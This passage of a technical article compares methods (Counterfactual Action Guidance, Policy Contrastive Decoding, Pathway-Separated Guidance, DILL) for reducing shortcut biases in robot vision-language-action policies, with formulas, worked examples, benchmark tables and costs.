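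A direct test would train policies on 2, 8 and 27 sub-datasets, once with a few tasks shared by all the sub-datasets and once with no shared tasks. The number of demonstrations should grow equally in both series. Researchers would then ask each policy to pick up an object that never appeared with that scene in its training data, and record which object the gripper touched first. If Xing and colleagues are right, policies trained without shared tasks should choose the wrong object more often as sub-datasets are added, even if they get better at grasping.

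## Reducing bias by changing the policy

Developers who can't record new demonstrations can still change how a policy uses the existing ones. Some methods correct a trained policy's movements while the robot runs, by comparing its predictions with and without some piece of information. Others change the training so that misleading cues influence the movements less.

### Comparing predictions with and without the instruction

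In Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), which Fang and colleagues developed, the robot computes two movements from the same camera images. One, $a_{\text{cond}}$, comes from the policy with the instruction. The other, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, comes from a policy that receives no instruction. The difference between them estimates what the words contribute, and CAG enlarges it:

$$a=a_{\text{uncond}}+w\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}})$$

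The guidance scale $w$ sets the strength of the correction. At $w=1$ the formula returns the policy's ordinary movement, and higher values give the instruction more influence.

Suppose the movement is a single number, where −1 takes the gripper to the mug, the scene's usual target, and +1 takes it to the bowl. If the instruction asks for the bowl and the prediction is −0.8 without the instruction and −0.2 with it, the instruction shifts the prediction 0.6 towards the bowl but leaves it on the mug's side. With $w=1.5$ the result is $-0.8+1.5\times0.6=0.1$, just on the bowl's side. With $w=3$ it is 1.0, exactly at the bowl, and with $w=5$ it is 2.2, far past it. Fang and colleagues found in practice that stronger guidance reduced the policy's tendency to do the usual task, but too much made the arm inaccurate. They settled on 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more on the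 image.

The movement without an instruction can come from the same policy with the words left out, which needs no further training, or from a separate vision-only model trained on the same demonstrations. The table shows both versions on LIBERO-CF, the benchmark of new tasks in familiar scenes.

| Policy | Source of the comparison | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the scene's usual task |
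|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 | Same policy, no words | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| π0.5 | Vision-only model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| π0 | No guidance | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0 | Vision-only model | 37.3% | 10.4% | 25.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No guidance | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Vision-only model | 11.3% | 2.1% | 41.0% |

CAG prevented the usual task far more often than it produced the requested one. With the vision-only model, π0 completed the usual task 19 percentage points less often but the requested task only about 1 point more often, possibly because CAG extrapolates from two finished movements and the result may not resemble anything a demonstrator did. Even π0.5, which gained the most, completed the usual task more often than the requested one.

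Fang and colleagues also tried training a single policy with the instruction sometimes left out, a standard technique for guiding image generators. On the tasks based on LIBERO-Spatial, this reduced how often π0.5 touched the requested object from 39.3% of attempts to 9.5%, even with guidance. They explain that leaving out instructions during training weakened the policy's response to them.

On a real arm, the version with a vision-only model raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points. It helped less with the three identical cups. When asked for the left or right one, the arm still took the middle cup in 12 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 of 20 without guidance.

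A further experiment varied how many demonstrations π0.5 had for four little-practised requests, with ten trials of each:

| Demonstrations per request | Successes without guidance | Successes with CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

One demonstration with guidance did about as well as two without it. With no demonstrations, the policy succeeded only when asked to put the cup on the plate, and CAG had no effect on the other three requests. CAG can only strengthen the policy's existing response to an instruction, so it can't supply a missing skill.

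### Comparing images with and without the target

Policy Contrastive Decoding (PCD) changes the image but not the instruction. In *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the policy's predictions for the original image with its predictions for a copy in which the target object is hidden. If the policy would make a movement whether or not the target is visible, something else in the input must be prompting that movement.

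To hide the object, a person or an object detector first marks it in the opening image. Tracking software then follows it through later images, and another program fills in the background where it stood. PCD combines the two sets of probabilities as follows:

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid o,\ell)=\frac{1}{C}\;\pi(a\mid o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid o,\ell)}{\pi(a\mid\hat o,\ell)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $o$ is the original image, $\hat o$ the one with the target hidden, and $\ell$ the instruction. $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

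Suppose a policy has a 60% probability of reaching for a familiar place and a 40% probability of reaching for the target. With the target hidden, these become 90% and 10%. At $\alpha=1$, the familiar place scores $0.6\times0.6/0.9=0.4$ and the target scores $0.4\times0.4/0.1=1.6$. Dividing each score by their sum gives 20% and 80%, so the arm is now more likely to reach for the target.

Policies such as π0 produce sample movements instead of a list of probabilities, so PCD draws several samples and estimates a smooth distribution from them. It treats each dimension of the movement as independent, which is a simplification because a gripper's sideways and forward movements usually depend on each other.

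Wu and colleagues tested PCD on nine tasks in the SIMPLER simulator. When a person marked the target with a point, average success rose from 17% to 24% for OpenVLA, from 16% to 21% for Octo (an earlier general-purpose policy), and from 65% to 70% for π0. These are gains of 7, 5 and 5 percentage points, which they report as relative gains of 41%, 31% and 8%. On real-robot tasks, they report a relative gain of 108% for π0, which could mean a rise from 10% to about 21% or from 40% to about 83%.

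Success rates fell on some tasks with PCD. π0's success at putting an eggplant in a basket fell from 93% to between 86% and 88%, depending on how the target was marked. Octo closed the drawer in 33% of attempts without PCD and in 16% with PCD when a detector marked the target.

In principle, PCD should weaken both the scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut, since either can send the arm to a familiar place whether or not the target is visible. But it relies on a person or a detector to identify the object the instruction refers to. If the detector marks the wrong cup, the contrast will strengthen the policy's response to that cup.

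### When stronger words strengthen the wrong habit

CAG strengthens every effect of the instruction. In π0.5, that includes the effect of the direct pathway, which steers the robot towards a moved object's old position and so works against the grounding pathway. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* introduces Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), which builds on the masking experiments to correct the two pathways separately.

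π0.5 generates a chunk of movements in ten passes. In each pass, the network predicts a velocity $v$, which here means how to adjust the unfinished chunk rather than how fast the gripper should move. PSG computes this velocity three times from the same unfinished chunk: once normally, once with each pathway masked. The differences give the effect of each pathway:

$$v_g=v-v_{\text{grounding masked}},\qquad v_d=v-v_{\text{direct masked}}$$

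The grounding mask stops the main camera's image tokens from reading the nouns in the instruction. The direct mask stops the action tokens from reading any of the instruction. PSG then uses the corrected velocity

$$\tilde v=v+5\,v_g-v_d$$

which amplifies the grounding effect and removes the direct one. It leaves the opening and closing of the gripper unchanged.

A one-dimensional example shows how PSG differs from CAG. Suppose negative velocities move the arm towards the soup's old position and positive ones move it towards the new position. The normal velocity is −0.3. It falls to −0.4 when the grounding pathway is masked and rises to 0.1 when the direct pathway is masked, so the grounding pathway's effect, $v_g$, is 0.1 and the direct pathway's effect, $v_d$, is −0.4. If the two effects add up, the velocity without an instruction is 0. CAG strengthens the whole instruction, so a factor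 of 1.5 gives −0.45 and moves the arm faster towards the wrong position. PSG gives $-0.3+0.5+0.4=0.6$, which moves the arm towards the right one.

This happened with the alphabet soup in LIBERO. After the soup swapped places with the butter, π0.5 reached the soup in 21 of 50 episodes. With CAG it reached the soup in only 5, and in most of the rest it closed the gripper on the butter. With PSG it reached the soup in 42. CAG helped with some other objects, including the orange juice, so strengthening the whole instruction doesn't always steer the policy towards the object's old position.

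### CAG and PSG on the same policy

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* also compares the two methods more broadly on π0.5, using the training-free version of CAG. A reach means the gripper closes first on the requested object or, in tasks without a grasp, touches it first.

| Test | Measure | π0.5 alone | With CAG | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects, LIBERO-Object | Reaches | 22.0% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
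| | Successes | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Moved objects, three suites | Reaches | 62.6% | 61.1% | 76.5% |
| | Successes | 31.7% | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| New requests, three LIBERO-CF suites | Reaches | 17.7% | 24.7% | 30.9% |
| | Successes | 12.3% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Original LIBERO tasks | Successes | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |

PSG has a clear advantage when objects have moved, which is where the instruction shortcut does the most harm. For new requests in unchanged scenes, the two methods succeed equally often. The version of CAG with a separate vision-only model matches them, with a reach rate of 30.7% and a success rate of 19.0%.

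The comparison somewhat favours PSG, because PSG's developers ran it and tuned PSG's two weights partly on tasks with moved objects, but ran CAG at its recommended setting. On LIBERO-Object episodes that shared no task or starting state with those used for tuning, PSG reached the moved object 42.5% of the time, compared with 27.9% for CAG and 18.2% for π0.5 alone. PSG's lead is therefore smaller on new episodes, but it doesn't depend on the tuning.

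Both parts of the correction help the policy reach the right object. In a separate test of 200 episodes, π0.5 alone reached the moved object 42 times. Removing the direct effect raised this to 75, amplifying the grounding effect raised it to 89, and doing both raised it to 105.

The averages hide large differences between objects. With PSG, the policy reached for the milk in 46 of 50 episodes, up from 0, but it never reached the salad dressing, barbecue sauce or ketchup, and it reached the tomato sauce only once. The policy's attention barely favored the barbecue sauce when it was the named object, so PSG had little grounding to amplify. The same limit applies to π0, which reached moved objects in 6 of 500 episodes with PSG and never completed a task.

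Further training can help where PSG fails. RSS, a further-trained version of π0.5 that amplifies the whole instruction much as CAG does, reached the salad dressing, the barbecue sauce and the tomato sauce in at least 98% of episodes. Whether amplifying the instruction strengthens a shortcut therefore seems to depend on how the policy has learned to use the words.

Distance is another limit. In LIBERO-Goal scenes where the target had moved more than 30 cm, PSG raised the share of episodes in which the arm reached it from 24% to 50%. When the researchers replaced PSG's grounding effect with a push in the true direction of the object, that share rose to 81%, but only 18% of episodes succeeded, so most attempts failed even when the arm reached the right object.

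### Training a policy to leave out appearance

Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead (DILL) changes the training instead of correcting the finished policy. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) first train two networks that each turn a short video clip into a vector. One vector is meant to describe what is happening in the task, and the other how the scene looks.

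The training clips come in pairs. For the task network, a pair shows the same moment with two appearances, such as different camera angles or backgrounds. For the appearance network, a pair shows different moments with the same alteration, such as the same blur. Both networks learn by picking out a clip's partner from a batch:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i,z_i^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i,z_k^{+})/\tau\big)}$$

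$z_i$ is a clip's vector, $z_i^{+}$ is its partner's, $B$ is the number of pairs, and $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. The loss falls when each vector is closer to its partner than to the others. Another penalty discourages correlation between the task vector and the appearance vector, but the two may still share information.

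The policy then learns to predict the task vector of the next few frames from the current image and instruction. This prediction is called the "lookahead". The policy also forms a summary of the present scene, and the same kind of penalty keeps this summary separate from the appearance vector. The part that generates movements receives only the prediction and the summary. After training, the robot runs without the two video networks.

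Kim and colleagues ran several versions of the policy on Xing and colleagues' LIBERO test, which swaps the camera angles paired with each task in training. The table shows the results. A shortcut score of 1 again means that the policy always followed the camera angle instead of the request.

| Version | Success, familiar pairs | Success, swapped pairs | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68% | 0% | 0.73 |
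| With the altered images | 82% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Lookahead that includes appearance | 76% | 0% | 0.65 |
| DILL without lookahead | 50% | 62% | 0.03 |
| Full DILL | 66% | 58% | 0.05 |

Separating appearance from the task, rather than predicting the future, removed the shortcut. The version without lookahead avoided the shortcut just as well, while a lookahead that kept the appearance information didn't help. Lookahead seems to help mainly with familiar pairs, where success was 66% with it and 50% without.

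Kim and colleagues found a similar result on a real arm. When they swapped the pairing of target colour and viewpoint, the ordinary policy followed the request in 29.7% of trials and DILL in 80.2%. A version of DILL that used the current task vector instead of a future one reached 83.3%, and neither version took the shortcut in any trial. Under visual changes that the video networks had not been trained on, such as moving backgrounds, DILL succeeded in 82.0% of trials, the current-vector version in 77.2% and the ordinary policy in 64.0%.

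On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, background or image noise, DILL succeeded in an average of 69.1% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 57.7%. DILL's lead comes from the camera changes, where it succeeded in 68.4% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 10.4%. OpenVLA-OFT did better on average across the other three changes, with 73% to DILL's 69%, and on the original tasks, with 95.3% to DILL's 81.6%. A control policy with DILL's design and altered images, but ordinary training, averaged 38.2% under the changes, so DILL's robustness doesn't come from the images alone.

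DILL still depends on a person's judgement about what is irrelevant. Its developers decided that viewpoint, background, lighting and image quality shouldn't matter, and the video networks learned to separate those factors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover correlations with object layouts, starting poses, wording or demonstrators' habits. If milk always stood in one corner during training, its position would count as part of the task, so DILL wouldn't be trained to discard it.

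### What each method costs and leaves unsolved

| Method | Extra training | Extra computation while running | Effect on familiar tasks | Main remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAG without training | None | About 1.6 times the time | LIBERO success falls from 96.7% to 87.7% | Can send the arm back to an object's old place |
| CAG with a vision-only model | About 3 hours on eight GPUs for LIBERO | About 1.7 times the time, nearly twice the memory | No clear loss on a real arm | π0.5 still does the usual task more often than the requested one |
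| PCD | None | Predictions for a second image, plus tracking and filling in | Mixed, with losses on some tasks | Needs something else to find the target |
| PSG | None | About 1.5 times the time | LIBERO success falls from 96.7% to 95.2% | Fails where the policy can't link the name to the object |
| DILL | 273 GPU-hours once, then 42% more for each fine-tuning | Under 1% more time | 66%, against 68% with ordinary training, in the camera test | Correlations with layout, wording or habits |

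The running times come from different computers, so small differences between them mean little. In the one test that timed CAG and PSG on the same machine, π0.5 took 0.15 to 0.17 seconds per prediction alone, 0.24 with CAG, and about 0.25 with PSG.

CAG's loss on familiar LIBERO tasks comes mostly from the suite of long tasks, where success fell from 92.4% to 73.0%. On the real arm, in four scenes with short tasks, CAG succeeded in 36 of 40 familiar attempts, compared with 34 for π0.5 alone. The difference between the LIBERO and real-arm results may be due to the length of the tasks or to the separate vision-only model, which only the real arm used. DILL's loss on familiar pairs looks larger when the baseline is the policy trained on the same altered images, which succeeded on 82% of them.

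The right choice therefore depends on which shortcut an audit finds. If the policy follows the camera angle, there is good evidence for using DILL, but it requires time to retrain. If the arm returns to an object's old place, PSG takes fewer resources than DILL and only slightly reduces performance on familiar tasks, but it works only if the policy can still locate the object by name. PSG was tested only in simulation and requires access to the network's attention, whereas PCD needs only the policy's predictions.

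None of the four methods targets how an arm holds the right object, and PCD could even reinforce a habitual grasp. If a policy always takes a mug by the handle, it has no reason to reach there when the mug is hidden, so contrasting the images with and without the mug makes the handle even more likely. Demonstrations with other grasps would address that preference more directly.
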